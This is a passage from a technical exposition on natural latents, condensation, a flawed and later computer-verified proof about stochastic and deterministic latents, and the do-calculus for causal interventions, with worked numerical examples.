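3. Attach another copy to X₂. This gives R ← X₁ ← M → X₂ → R and adds at most H(R | X₂).
4. Drop X₁ and X₂, which leaves R ← M → R.

Dropping variables can't increase a KL divergence. The product that remains after step 4 satisfies R ← M → R exactly, so by factorisation transfer the true distribution satisfies it to within the total error so far. The error of R ← M → R is H(R | M), and therefore

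H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

In words, the uncertainty that M leaves about R is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors.

Information theory gives the same bound without diagrams:

1. H(R | M) = I(R; X₁ | M) + H(R | M, X₁)
2. ≤ I({R, X₂}; X₁ | M) + H(R | X₁)
3. = I(X₂; X₁ | M) + I(R; X₁ | M, X₂) + H(R | X₁)
4. ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₂) + H(R | X₁).

Line 1 splits the uncertainty about R into the part that X₁ removes and the part it leaves. Line 2 holds because including X₂ can only add information, and no longer conditioning on M can only add uncertainty. Line 3 is the chain rule. Line 4 holds because the information about R cannot exceed the uncertainty about R.

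The theorem requires M and R to be in the same model, but Alice's latent is not in Bob's model. Redundancy solves this problem because if Alice's latent equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), Bob can compute it from the observables. He assigns the observables the same probabilities as Alice does, so the two functions always agree in his model too.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent is a redund, so every mediator determines it. This makes it the smallest mediator, since any other contains at least as much information. For example, if Bob tracks both the colour of the dice and the first number, he still knows the colour.

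A natural latent is also a mediator, so it determines every redund and is therefore the largest one. Two natural latents determine each other, so they differ only in how they label their values. In the approximate case, each leaves only a little uncertainty about the other.

If Alice's latent is natural, then by minimality it is guaranteed to be a function of any mediator that Bob could use. Naturality is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is fixed it can't vary with X₂, so it trivially mediates between them. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so X₁ must determine her latent. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine it as well. Her latent is therefore a redund, and since she already needed it to mediate, it is natural.

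This argument also shows that the bound is at most twice the worst-case uncertainty about Alice's latent. The uncertainty is exactly H(R | X₁) if Bob uses X₁ and H(R | X₂) if he uses X₂, so the worst case is at least the larger of the two. For any exact mediator, the theorem limits the uncertainty to their sum, which is at most twice the larger.

A Bob who just memorises one observable is an odd agent, though. With limited memory, he couldn't always memorise it, and Alice might then be able to guarantee translation for latents that are not natural. Wentworth and Lorell's claim that the latent must be natural covers only the case where nothing further restricts Bob's choice.

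### The median of a thousand coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, X₁ and X₂, and takes the median of each. Before the first flip, she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The bias is an exact mediator because the flips are independent once it is fixed. R is the median of the first batch, which is 1 if at least half of the flips are heads and 0 otherwise.

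The first batch determines R exactly, so one redundancy error is zero. The other is the uncertainty about R for someone who sees only the second batch. Calculating it requires the probability that the first batch has at least 500 heads, given each possible number of heads in the second batch, from 0 to 1,000. The average entropy of R over these cases is 0.058 bits.

A rough check gives the same answer. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only when the bias is in an interval about 0.06 wide around 1/2. The uncertainty in that interval is roughly 1 bit, so the average over all biases is about 0.06 bits.

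Wentworth and Lorell count the larger redundancy error twice, so they conclude that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. They leave improving this bound to 0.058 bits as an exercise, which can be done by keeping the two errors separate, since one of them is zero. The true figure is about 0.041 bits, because the bias predicts the first batch better than another thousand flips do.

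An entropy of h bits means that the best guess is wrong at most h/2 of the time. The guarantee of 0.12 bits therefore implies that someone who knows the bias would misjudge the median at most 6% of the time. The actual rate is about 1.3%.

### Grouping many observables into two blocks

Suppose Alice's latent is the weather, and there are 18 weather sensors, each right 90% of the time. One sensor leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the weather. If X₁ and X₂ are single sensors, the guarantee is 0.94 bits, which is almost useless because the weather has an entropy of only 1 bit. If X₁ is nine sensors and X₂ is the other nine, each block leaves only 0.0046 bits, and the guarantee improves to 0.009 bits.

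Wentworth and Lorell also recommend grouping 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias into two blocks of 500. A single roll gives little evidence about the bias, so the strict form of redundancy fails for single rolls. One can weaken it to require only that any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate, but the error bound they prove for that condition grows with the number of observables. With two blocks, there are only two redundancy errors to add, and each block contains plenty of evidence about the bias.

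After grouping the rolls into two blocks, Bob can still use any latent he could have used before, because a latent that makes all the rolls independent of one another also makes the two blocks independent. He can also use some new latents, since dependence within a block no longer matters.

### When a natural latent exists

For an exact natural latent to exist, some function of X₁ must always equal some function of X₂, and the observables must be independent given that shared value. The dice meet this condition because their colours always match. Two single weather sensors don't, because all four combinations of readings are possible, so the only functions that always agree are constants. Wentworth and Lorell note in an earlier post that when every combination is possible, an exact natural latent exists only if the observables are already independent. A little noise is enough to rule out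 an exact natural latent, so practical cases depend on approximation.

The errors of several candidates show how much the approximation can cost.

| Observables | Candidate latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy errors (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensors | a constant | 0.32 | 0 and 0 |
| Two sensors | the weather | 0 | 0.47 and 0.47 |
| Two sensors | the first reading | 0 | 0 and 0.68 |
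| Two blocks of nine sensors | the weather | 0 | 0.005 and 0.005 |
| Two batches of 1,000 flips | the median of the first batch | 2.9 | 0 and 0.058 |
| Two batches of 1,000 flips | the first batch's share of heads, in ten equal bands | 1.0 | 0 and 0.44 |
| Two batches of 1,000 flips | the exact bias | 0 | infinite |

None of the coin latents is close to natural in absolute terms. The median is a good redund but a poor mediator, since the batches share about 3.9 bits and the median accounts for less than one. The exact bias is a real number, so no finite number of flips can determine it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore take the bias "to reasonable precision", but finer bands raise the redundancy error and coarser ones raise the mediation error. More flips don't remove this trade-off, because the batches then share finer detail about the bias too. The extra flips do make the error small compared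 with the information shared.

Temperature in a gas is the intuitive case where the shared information is large. If a gas is at equilibrium in a fixed container, each of two well-separated chunks alone gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Because molecular motion is chaotic, the chunks' detailed states are nearly independent given the temperature. A few cubic centimetres of air contain about 10²⁰ molecules, enough to determine the temperature to around ten digits, or about 30 bits, so losing a bit or two to rounding matters little.

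Bob might explain the relation between the chunks by the paths of all the molecules in the gas between them. That latent is far more detailed than temperature, but it still determines the temperature. Temperature determines whether the gas is above 50 °C, because that is a redund. Wentworth and Lorell also expect natural latents across time, when a system scrambles most of its state but conserves part of it.

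### Reading human concepts in an AI's model

Researchers who study natural latents hope to use them to inspect AI systems. *Shallow Review's Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, describes the aim as finding the concepts a system uses and using them to check its safety properties. It estimates that between one and ten people work on this full time.

Suppose Alice is a person and Bob is an AI. To express Alice's concept in terms of Bob's latent, her concept need only be a redund and Bob's latent need only be a mediator. For example, suppose either of two video feeds is enough to show whether a dog is in a garden. If Bob has variables that explain everything the feeds have in common, some function of those variables gives whether the dog is there. This is most useful when Alice can't see the feeds. If the feeds haven't been recorded yet, and Bob has evidence about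 them that Alice lacks, she could read a forecast about the dog from Bob's variables.

The theorem guarantees that this function exists, but doesn't give a way to find or compute it. If the AI's latent is a stored copy of one feed, the function has to recognise dogs in video, and reading the latent is no easier than watching the feed. The theorem also covers only concepts that the observables determine. Someone who worries that an intruder has tampered with both cameras wants to know what is really in the garden, which neither feed determines.

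Alice and Bob must also divide their observations the same way. Suppose cameras 1 and 3 show a hall lamp and cameras 2 and 4 show a porch lamp, and each lamp is on half the time, independently of the other. Alice separates cameras 1 and 2 from cameras 3 and 4. Both of her halves show both lamps, so her natural latent is the state of the two lamps. Bob separates cameras 1 and 3 from cameras 2 and 4. His halves are independent, so a constant mediates between them, and it carries none of the 2 bits in Alice's latent.

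The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that the predictions agree exactly. Suppose Alice believes that two backups of a file are always identical, and her latent is the content of the first. Bob agrees, except that he gives a probability of 0.001 to a fault that replaces each backup with its own random string of 1,000 bits. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most about 0.001. But if Bob's latent is the original file together with whether the fault occurred, it leaves 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 bit of uncertainty about Alice's latent, compared with zero under her model.

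Even when the predictions agree, the bound can be too loose to be useful for rare events. A fault with a probability of 1% has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so Bob's latent could meet a bound of 0.12 bits and contain no information about the fault. For safety work, the bound has to be small compared with the entropy of the concept.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that every observable shares. Suppose there is a third die whose colour is unrelated to that of the other two. The first two still share their colour, but the third die can't reveal it, so no natural latent exists over all three. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers this kind of partial sharing.

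Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory with the analogy of an information desk. Clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The task is to organise the notebooks so that the total amount of text fetched is small whatever the visitor asks.

In the probabilistic version, observables replace the questions and latents replace the notebooks. The latents tagged with an observable must together determine it. A query's score is the entropy of the latents it fetches, not counting information already provided by those with wider tags. This score can't be less than the joint entropy of the observables in the query, and a condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every query.

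For the original pair of dice, the costs in bits are as follows.

| How the latents are organised | Query about one die | Query about both |
|---|---|---|
| Colour tagged with both dice, each number with its own die | 3.58 | 6.17 |
| Each die's colour and number stored together, with no shared latent | 3.58 | 7.17 |
| Everything in one latent tagged with both dice | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| Lowest possible cost | 3.58 | 6.17 |

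Only the first arrangement is perfect, and its latent tagged with both dice is the natural latent. A third die would add latents with their own tag.

In *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) show that a natural latent with error ε gives a condensation with error at most 2ε, in which the latent carries every tag and each observable keeps its remaining detail. In the other direction, collecting a condensation's latents that have more than one tag gives a weaker natural latent, recoverable from all but one of the observables. This is a full natural latent when there is no further structure that only some of the observables share.

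Condensation has its own agreement theorem. For any set of tags, the latents that carry all of them form a bundle, and the corresponding bundles in two perfect condensations determine each other. Gillen and Chiang show that the uniqueness of natural latents is a special case of this. If the condensations are only nearly perfect, information can end up in latents with neighbouring tags, so the guarantee applies to a somewhat larger bundle in one of the two.

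Perfect condensation is demanding because any single observable must determine every latent that carries its tag, which is deterministic redundancy again. Demski notes that a good condensation is not always possible, even approximately. One example is XOR, where the variables are two fair coin flips and whether they match. Any two of these are independent, so no two can share a latent. Storing all three separately means reading 3 bits instead of 2 to answer a query about all of them. Demski also objects that the theory ignores the amount of computation required and that its rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial.

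Eisenstat (2026) loosens the conditions in *Research directions in condensation*, so that a latent need only be recoverable from enough of its observables. In one example, each observation is the sum of the rolls of two dice from a large collection, and the latents include the biases of the dice, which can be recovered only from many sums together. Some of the resulting guarantees are also looser. For example, if two people summarise a random walk by its position at different times, their latents won't match, but a few of one person's latents will nearly determine each of the other's. Eisenstat asks for less artificial examples and says it is still unclear how wide a range of cases the theorems cover.

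### Tests on trained models

Wentworth and Lorell point to indirect evidence that concepts converge, such as successful merges of separately trained neural networks. This fits the theorem but doesn't test it, since networks might resemble each other because they have similar designs and training data.

*Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration (2025)* reports a more controlled experiment on a related question. The researchers generated data for two agents by passing hidden variables, some shared and some private to each agent, through a random invertible function. An autoencoder trained to prefer sparse connections recovered most of the hidden variables, in settings with up to 1,024 dimensions. The experiment shows that a method can find shared variables when the data are built to contain them, but not whether agents that learn separately come to use the same ones.

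In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) calculated condensation costs for small language models. He took 50,000 short stretches of data, read a model's internal activations at the end of each one, and extracted features by several methods. These included a sparse autoencoder, which describes each input with a few active features out of many, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation. He used random directions as a control. He then turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable and tagged it with the word positions it correlated with.

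In artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the saving that the true concepts would give. At the best threshold for counting a feature as active, features were active 15% of the time, exactly as often as the planted concepts occurred. On the openings of children's stories, the autoencoder again beat PCA, and PCA beat random directions, though by smaller margins. The order was the same for a tiny model and for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019.

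PCA did clearly better than the autoencoder on a task in which GPT-2 had to recognise that a word had appeared before. The shared concept was which of 50 words had been repeated. The autoencoder's features picked out single words, each of which applied to about 2% of inputs, while PCA's features split the 50 words into broad groups and so conveyed more about all of them. When Kirchner reduced the number of words to eight, PCA's advantage shrank. The cost therefore seems to measure how well a method's assumptions suit the data, and Kirchner warns that it also depends on about a dozen choices in his procedure.

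He did not test the agreement theorem. Testing it would mean training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts with the same tags when both have low costs.

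## Checking a diagrammatic proof that holds only approximately

Wentworth and Lorell's translation guarantee requires each observable to determine Alice's latent almost completely. Many useful latents, such as the exact bias of a coin, fail this test. A weaker form of redundancy covers them, and Wentworth and Lorell have long tried to prove that little is lost by using it. Their first published proof was wrong. The error, the partial repair and the later computer-checked proof are all public, so the case is good for learning how approximate proofs fail.

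### Stochastic natural latents

A latent Λ over X₁ and X₂ is a stochastic natural latent when three quantities are small:

- the mediation error, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)
- one redundancy error, I(Λ; X₂ | X₁)
- the other redundancy error, I(Λ; X₁ | X₂).

The redundancy conditions mean that once either observable is known, the other adds almost no information about Λ, but neither observable has to determine Λ. A deterministic natural latent has to meet the stricter conditions that H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are small, so it is also a stochastic natural latent.

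Carol's two batches of 1,000 coin flips show the difference between deterministic and stochastic errors. The exact bias has infinite deterministic redundancy errors. But if we already have one batch, the other only narrows our estimate of the bias by a factor of √2, which provides half a bit of information. The stochastic errors are therefore 0, 0.5 and 0.5, for a total of 1 bit. Dividing the first batch's share of heads into ten bands gives a deterministic latent with a total error of 1.44 bits, which isn't much worse.

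Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that there is a constant C such that whenever a stochastic natural latent has total error ε, some deterministic one has total error at most Cε. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof and suggested that a factor of 2 or 3 would be fine. The result would let researchers look for stochastic natural latents, which are easier to find in data, and then use theorems about deterministic ones.

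### Why the exact case is easy

Suppose all three errors are zero. Draw a grid with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂, and keep only the cells with positive probability.

1. By the redundancy conditions, P(λ | x₁, x₂) equals both P(λ | x₁) and P(λ | x₂). Two cells in the same row or column therefore give the same probabilities for Λ.
2. Group together all the cells that one can reach from each other by moving along rows and columns. Each row or column lies in a single block, so X₁ alone fixes the block, and so does X₂.
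3. The observables are independent given Λ. Restricting them to one block restricts X₁ and X₂ separately, so they stay independent. Within a block Λ is only noise, so they are independent given the block alone.

The block's label is therefore an exact deterministic natural latent. For the factory's matching dice, Λ might be the colour together with an irrelevant coin toss. The blocks are then red and blue, and the label leaves out the coin toss.

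This argument fails with even a tiny amount of noise. If the factory mismatches one pair in a billion, every combination of colours is possible, so the whole grid is one block. The block's label is then a constant, even though colour is still very nearly a natural latent. An approximate proof therefore needs a different method.

### The proof of August 2025

In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell claimed that if the three stochastic errors are each at most ε, there is a latent whose deterministic errors are each at most 9ε.

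1. Resample the latent: discard Λ and draw a new value Λ′ from P(Λ | X₂). Λ′ depends on nothing but X₂, so I(Λ′; X₁ | X₂) is exactly zero. The other two errors are supposed to grow to at most 9ε.
2. Improve Λ′ until it is Pareto optimal, which means that no change can reduce one of the errors without increasing another.
3. Show by calculus that if two values of this latent can occur with the same X₂, they imply the same probabilities for X₁. Merging them then makes no error worse. After every such merger, each value of X₂ goes with one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of X₂.
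4. For a function g of X₂, I(g; X₂ | X₁) is the same as H(g | X₁), so the stochastic bounds are now deterministic ones.

Step 3 depends on the exact zero from step 1. Wentworth and Lorell found that Pareto-optimal latents without an exact zero often lack the structure that makes the mergers harmless.

*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) had proved the resampling step a day earlier. The proof begins by replacing Λ with a latent that equals Λ with probability α and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error by exactly α, so it seems enough to prove the bound for very small errors. For two distributions that are close together, KL divergence is about twice the squared Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary squared distance between their lists of square-root probabilities. Three moves of Hellinger distance d end at most 3d from the start, and squaring gives the factor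 of 9.

### The step that failed

Harwood and Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, report spending about 20 hours working through the proof before they found a fatal flaw. The approximation by Hellinger distance requires the two probabilities of each outcome to have a ratio close to 1. Scaling down by α makes the distributions close in absolute terms, but it multiplies both probabilities of a rare outcome by α, so their ratio doesn't change.

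Suppose one distribution gives an outcome probability z, the other gives it z/1,000,000, and both put the remaining probability on a second outcome. The KL divergence is about 6.4 times the approximation, however small z becomes. The third-order term in the series expansion shrinks only as fast as the second-order term, so a small z does not justify dropping it.

Wentworth at first thought the problem might not be fatal, because the whole series is multiplied by a probability that goes to zero. But the second-order term is multiplied by that probability too, and Harwood and Gillen also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, with a factor above 10.

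In a smaller counterexample, two servers, A and B, each handle half of all requests. X₁ is the server that handles a request and X₂ is the server named in the log. The log is right except that one request in a million goes to B but is logged under A. Λ is whether the request fails, which happens to 1% of A's requests and none of B's.

If we know which server handled a request, the log adds no information about failure, so I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = 0. If we know only the log, learning the server adds 1.45 × 10⁻⁸ bits. If we then resample Λ from the log, a request logged under A fails 1% of the time even if B handled it. The log is now informative about failure among B's requests, because only the two in a million logged under A can fail. As a result, I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁) is 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ bits, 13 times the larger of the original errors.

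The trouble comes from failed requests that B handled but the log assigns to A. Before resampling, there are none. KL divergence averages over the true distribution, so it doesn't directly penalize a model for expecting some. After resampling, they do occur, and we compare them with a model that makes them 500,000 times too rare.

As the probability p of a misrecorded request shrinks, the factor grows roughly as the natural logarithm of 0.5/p, so no constant can replace 9. The theorem assumes that every combination of server and log entry is possible, but giving the missing combination a far smaller probability barely changes the numbers. Wentworth and Lorell reached the same conclusion by modifying Harwood and Gillen's counterexample, using probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹. They then assigned a probability of more than 80% to the flaw being fatal to a large part of their theory.

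The server example refutes the resampling theorem but not the conjecture. Server and log still share almost a full bit of information once Λ is known, so Λ is a bad mediator and therefore not a natural latent.

### Testing a step numerically

Before publishing the resampling theorem, Wentworth and Lorell searched for the worst case and found a factor of about 8, which looked like good support for a bound of 9. In the server example, the factor passes 9 only when fewer than about 6 requests in 100,000 are misrecorded, so a search among ordinary-looking distributions will probably miss such cases. Wentworth and Lorell had seen counterexamples with nearly all the probability on one outcome, but took them for numerical error. Harwood and Gillen also suspected numerical error, and one of them spent a full day looking for the bug.

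This suspicion was reasonable. A conditional mutual information is a difference between two entropies. In the server example, if one request in 10²⁰ is misrecorded, both entropies are about 0.04 bits and they agree to about twenty digits. Standard floating-point numbers keep about sixteen digits, so the computed difference is either zero or rounding error.

A useful test of a single step therefore goes like this:

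1. Search for the highest ratio of the error after the step to the error before it.
2. Let the search vary the logarithms of the probabilities, so that it can reach very rare outcomes.
3. Recompute any violation with exact fractions, or with many more digits than the smallest probability needs.
4. Make the rare outcomes rarer still. If the ratio keeps growing, the bound can't be saved by a larger constant.

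Step 3 is also worth repeating in a different program. Harwood and Gillen switched from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, to Mathematica after finding that SymPy occasionally lost precision without warning.

### Resampling under Jensen–Shannon divergence

In October 2025 Lorell repaired the resampling step by measuring errors differently, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, M = (U + V)/2:

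JS(U ‖ V) = ½ D(U ‖ M) + ½ D(V ‖ M).

The JS divergence between U and V is the information that a sample carries about which distribution it came from, when a fair coin toss chooses between them. It is therefore never more than 1 bit. Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric and gives weight to outcomes that are common under either distribution.

The square root of the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from U to W is at most the distance from U to V plus the distance from V to W. Before resampling, let a be the JS error of the redundancy condition that resampling makes exact, b the error of the other redundancy condition, and m the mediation error. After resampling, the other redundancy error is at most (2√a + √b)² and the mediation error is at most (2√a + √m)². Both bounds are at most 5(a + b + m).

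The proof for b takes three steps. Let P be the original distribution, S be P with the latent redrawn from X₂, and T be P with the latent redrawn from X₁. Let R be S with the latent redrawn from X₁. The distance between two distributions is the square root of their JS divergence.

1. S is √a from P, and T is √b from P, so S and T are at most √a + √b apart.
2. Redrawing the latent from X₁ turns P into T and S into R. The same random operation can't move two distributions further apart, so T and R are at most √a apart.
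3. S and R are therefore at most 2√a + √b apart. The square of this distance is the new error.

In the server example, b is zero, so the bound is 4a. The actual factor on a is about 2, and it stays about 2 as misrecorded requests become rarer.

| Probability of a misrecorded request | Growth in error, KL | Growth in error, JS |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13 | 2.0 |
| 10⁻¹² | 27 | 2.0 |
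| 10⁻⁹⁰ | 205 | 2.0 |

Wentworth and Lorell also proved a related bound for KL divergence, D(P ‖ R) ≤ D(P ‖ S) + D(P ‖ T). It limits the error from redrawing the latent twice, provided we measure every divergence from P. With one misrecorded request in a million, D(P ‖ R) is only 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ bits. But the resampling step needs D(S ‖ R), which is the 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ bits found above. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped that a bound of this kind would hold for diagrams in general, but Lorell found numerical counterexamples.

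Switching to JS divergence everywhere would have drawbacks. The rules for combining diagrams add up errors using the chain rule for KL divergence, which JS divergence doesn't obey. Under JS divergence, the square roots of the errors add instead, so a chain of ten equally inaccurate steps could have 100 times the error of a single step, rather than 10 times. One commenter also argued that KL divergence is the right measure for asking which concepts a mind would adopt, because it measures the loss from using a wrong model. Lorell left the choice open. The later steps of the August proof still used mutual information, so his repair did not restore the whole proof.

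### Searching for the worst case

By January 2026 Harwood and Gillen had tried and failed to prove the conjecture in several ways. They had also looked for counterexamples by computing the best stochastic and deterministic latents for many distributions and comparing their total errors. With two binary observables, the worst ratio between these errors was 1.818.

Two fair bits that match 89% of the time come very close to this. Let Λ be a bit that equals their shared value 95% of the time when they match and is a fair coin toss when they differ. Each redundancy error is 0.103 bits and the mediation error is 0.070, for a total of 0.275. Among deterministic latents, a constant has no redundancy error but a mediation error of I(X₁; X₂) = 0.50 bits. A copy of one bit has no mediation error, but knowing the other bit still leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty about it. No other function of the two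 bits has a smaller total error, so the ratio of the best deterministic error to Λ's is 0.50/0.275 = 1.82.

For observables with three values each, the worst ratios clustered around 1.79. The search was less reliable here because the optimiser often stopped at a local optimum. If it misses the best deterministic latent, the ratio comes out too high, which explained the few larger values. If it misses the best stochastic latent, the ratio comes out too low, and the search could overlook a real counterexample.

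The constant and the copies exist for any pair of observables, so there is always a deterministic latent with error at most the smallest of I(X₁; X₂), H(X₁ | X₂) and H(X₂ | X₁). Harwood and Gillen hoped to show that no stochastic latent could do much better, but a commenter gave a counterexample in which X₁ and X₂ are strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, while the constant and the copies each have an error of k bits.

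### A proof checked by computer

In August 2026 Lorell announced a proof of the conjecture, after working on it for about a month with the help of language models. The proof is written in Lean, a formal proof language in which a small program, the kernel, checks every inference. The theorem states that there is a constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some function of them has a total deterministic error of at most C times the total stochastic error of any latent. The proof gives C = 1771. Lorell did not write a prose version because he considered the proof unfit for human readers.

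If the kernel accepts the proof, there isn't another bad approximation hidden in the argument. But the kernel doesn't check whether the formal theorem is the intended one. A definition could be subtly wrong, or the proof could rely on an added assumption. The quantifiers could also be in the wrong order, and "there is a C that works for every distribution" is much stronger than "for every distribution there is a C". A human has to check these things, but only in the statement and the definitions it uses, which are far shorter than the proof.

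There was good independent evidence for the proof in this case. Before Lorell's announcement, another researcher had written a formal version of the same conjecture without AI. He derived his version from Lorell's files with a small amount of connecting code, then ran the result through a checker designed to resist deliberate cheating. Other readers had language models review the proof, which is weaker evidence because, as one commenter pointed out, a model that reads another model's work may make the same errors.

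Two later incidents show why the statement needs checking. A commenter used a language model to prove a version for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number. He then noticed that the theorem covered latents recoverable from all but one of the observables, when he had meant latents recoverable from any single one. He later added proofs for both versions and the cases between them. In the other incident, a contributor reduced C to 698, but a reviewer found that the main theorems in the files still stated 1771.

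Contributors have since reduced C to 96. One commenter also posted a lower bound of 1.948, higher than any ratio the January search had found.

The size of C matters in practice. For two blocks of nine weather sensors, the weather has a total stochastic error of about 0.009 bits. With C = 1771, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 16 bits, which is useless because a constant latent has an error of only 0.99 bits. With C = 96, the bound is 0.88 bits, barely better than the constant. If C were 2, the bound would be 0.018 bits. Lorell also expects a proof of a nearly tight bound to explain more about why the theorem is true.

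### A stronger version that fails

The theorem limits the sum of the errors, so the deterministic latent may have a larger mediation error than the stochastic latent if its redundancy errors are small enough. One commenter proposed a version that forbids this. It requires the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic latent, with a redundancy error at most a constant times as large. Another commenter posted a counterexample from a language model that is simple enough to check by hand.

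Take the two fair bits that match 89% of the time. Let the latent V be a copy of X₁ with probability 0.01 and blank otherwise.

1. When V is blank, the bits share 0.50 bits as usual. When V is a copy, they share nothing more. The mediation error is 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.495 bits.
2. V depends only on X₁, so I(V; X₂ | X₁) = 0. The other redundancy error is 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005 bits.
3. A constant has a mediation error of 0.50 bits, which just misses the limit of 0.495.
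4. Any other function of the two bits has a redundancy error of at least 0.50 bits. To see this, put the four combinations in a 2 × 2 grid. A function that isn't constant must take different values within at least two of the four rows and columns, and each of these costs 0.25 bits.

The allowed latent with the smallest error therefore has 100 times the redundancy error of V. If V copies X₁ with probability 0.001, the factor is 1,000, so no constant bounds it.

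The counterexample depends on the limit being exact. If we let the mediation error rise by just 0.005 bits, the constant qualifies and has no redundancy error. A stochastic latent can mix two deterministic ones in any proportion by tossing a biased coin, which a function of the observables cannot do. Limiting the sum of the errors avoids the problem here, because V and the constant both have a total error of 0.50 bits.

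## Drawing a diagram with interventions and decisions

Alice and Bob only make predictions, and they agree on the probabilities. Those probabilities aren't enough to work out what will happen if a prankster tampers with a sensor, or if a company changes what its recommender system shows. For that, the arrows have to show the direction of causation. If an agent chooses something, the diagram also needs nodes for its decisions and goals.

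### Seeing a report and forcing one

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside. On the diagram, we delete every arrow into X. In the factorised distribution, we drop the factor for X and replace X with x in the other factors, which otherwise stay the same.

For the weather S and sensor A, the diagram S → A stands for P(S) P(A | S). When A reports rain, the probability of rain is 90%. If a prankster rewires A so that it always reports rain, the factor P(A | S) disappears and only P(S) remains, so the probability of rain is still 50%. The other sensor, B, then reports rain with probability 50%, compared with 82% when A reports rain without interference.

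The reversed diagram, A → S, is equivalent, so it fits the same observations. But A has no incoming arrow to delete in this diagram, so the factor P(S | A) remains and the diagram predicts a 90% chance of rain after the rewiring.

*Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* represents interventions in an ordinary independence diagram by adding a node F with an arrow to A. F is either "idle" or the value that someone forces on A. The diagrams S → A and A → S then become F → A ← S, where S is independent of F, and F → A → S, where S may depend on F. They are no longer equivalent, so an experiment that varies F can distinguish them.

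### Structural causal models and counterfactuals

Suppose it rained and the sensor wrongly reported sun. What would it have reported if that day had been sunny? This is a counterfactual question, and a diagram with probabilities is not enough to answer it. We need a structural causal model, which has four parts:

- background variables, which contain all the randomness
- the variables in the diagram
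- a function for each of these, which computes its value from its parents and its background variable
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

Everitt and colleagues give each variable its own independent background variable. An intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x. A soft intervention replaces the function for X with another function, such as one that describes a less accurate sensor.

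To answer the counterfactual question, we update the background variables on what actually happened, set the weather to sun, and recompute the sensor's report. In one model, a single background event makes the sensor err regardless of the weather. The sensor did err, so on a sunny day it would certainly have reported rain. In another model, the background variable contains two independent errors, one that matters only in rain and one only in sun. In that case, the sensor would have reported rain with probability 0.1.

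Both models give the same probabilities for every observation and every intervention on the weather and the report, so no experiment on those two variables could distinguish the models. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) describes Pearl's "ladder" of three levels of causal question: association, intervention and counterfactuals. The sensor example shows that each level needs assumptions that can't be derived from the level below.

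### The three rules of the do-calculus

Experiments can be expensive or impossible, so it helps to know when ordinary observations can replace them. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) states three rules for working this out. Each rule applies when a d-separation condition holds in the diagram with some arrows deleted.

1. We may drop or add an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z once we delete the arrows into X. For example, after someone forces the alarm to sound, the weather gives no further information about whether the neighbour takes in her washing.
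2. We may exchange an intervention for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z once we delete the arrows into X and out of Z. Making it rain would affect a sensor just as seeing rain predicts.
3. We may drop or add an intervention: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z once we delete the arrows into X and into every member of Z that is not an ancestor of W. Forcing the alarm doesn't change the weather.

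The exception for ancestors in rule 3 matters when we observe something downstream of the intervention. Washing being brought in is normally evidence of rain, but not if someone forced the alarm, so we can't ignore the intervention once we know about the washing.

Suppose the alarm C sounds exactly when at least one sensor reports rain, and a burglar wants to silence it by forcing sensor A to report sun. The rules let us express the effect of forcing A's report in terms of quantities we can observe.

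1. By ordinary probability, P(c | do(a)) = Σₛ P(c | do(a), s) P(s | do(a)).
2. By rule 2, P(c | do(a), s) = P(c | a, s), because the weather blocks the only other path from A to C.
3. By rule 3, P(s | do(a)) = P(s).
4. Therefore P(c | do(a)) = Σₛ P(c | a, s) P(s).

With A stuck on sun, the alarm sounds when B reports rain, which has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A burglar who relied on past records would underestimate this probability, because on days when A reported sun without interference, the alarm sounded only 18% of the time.

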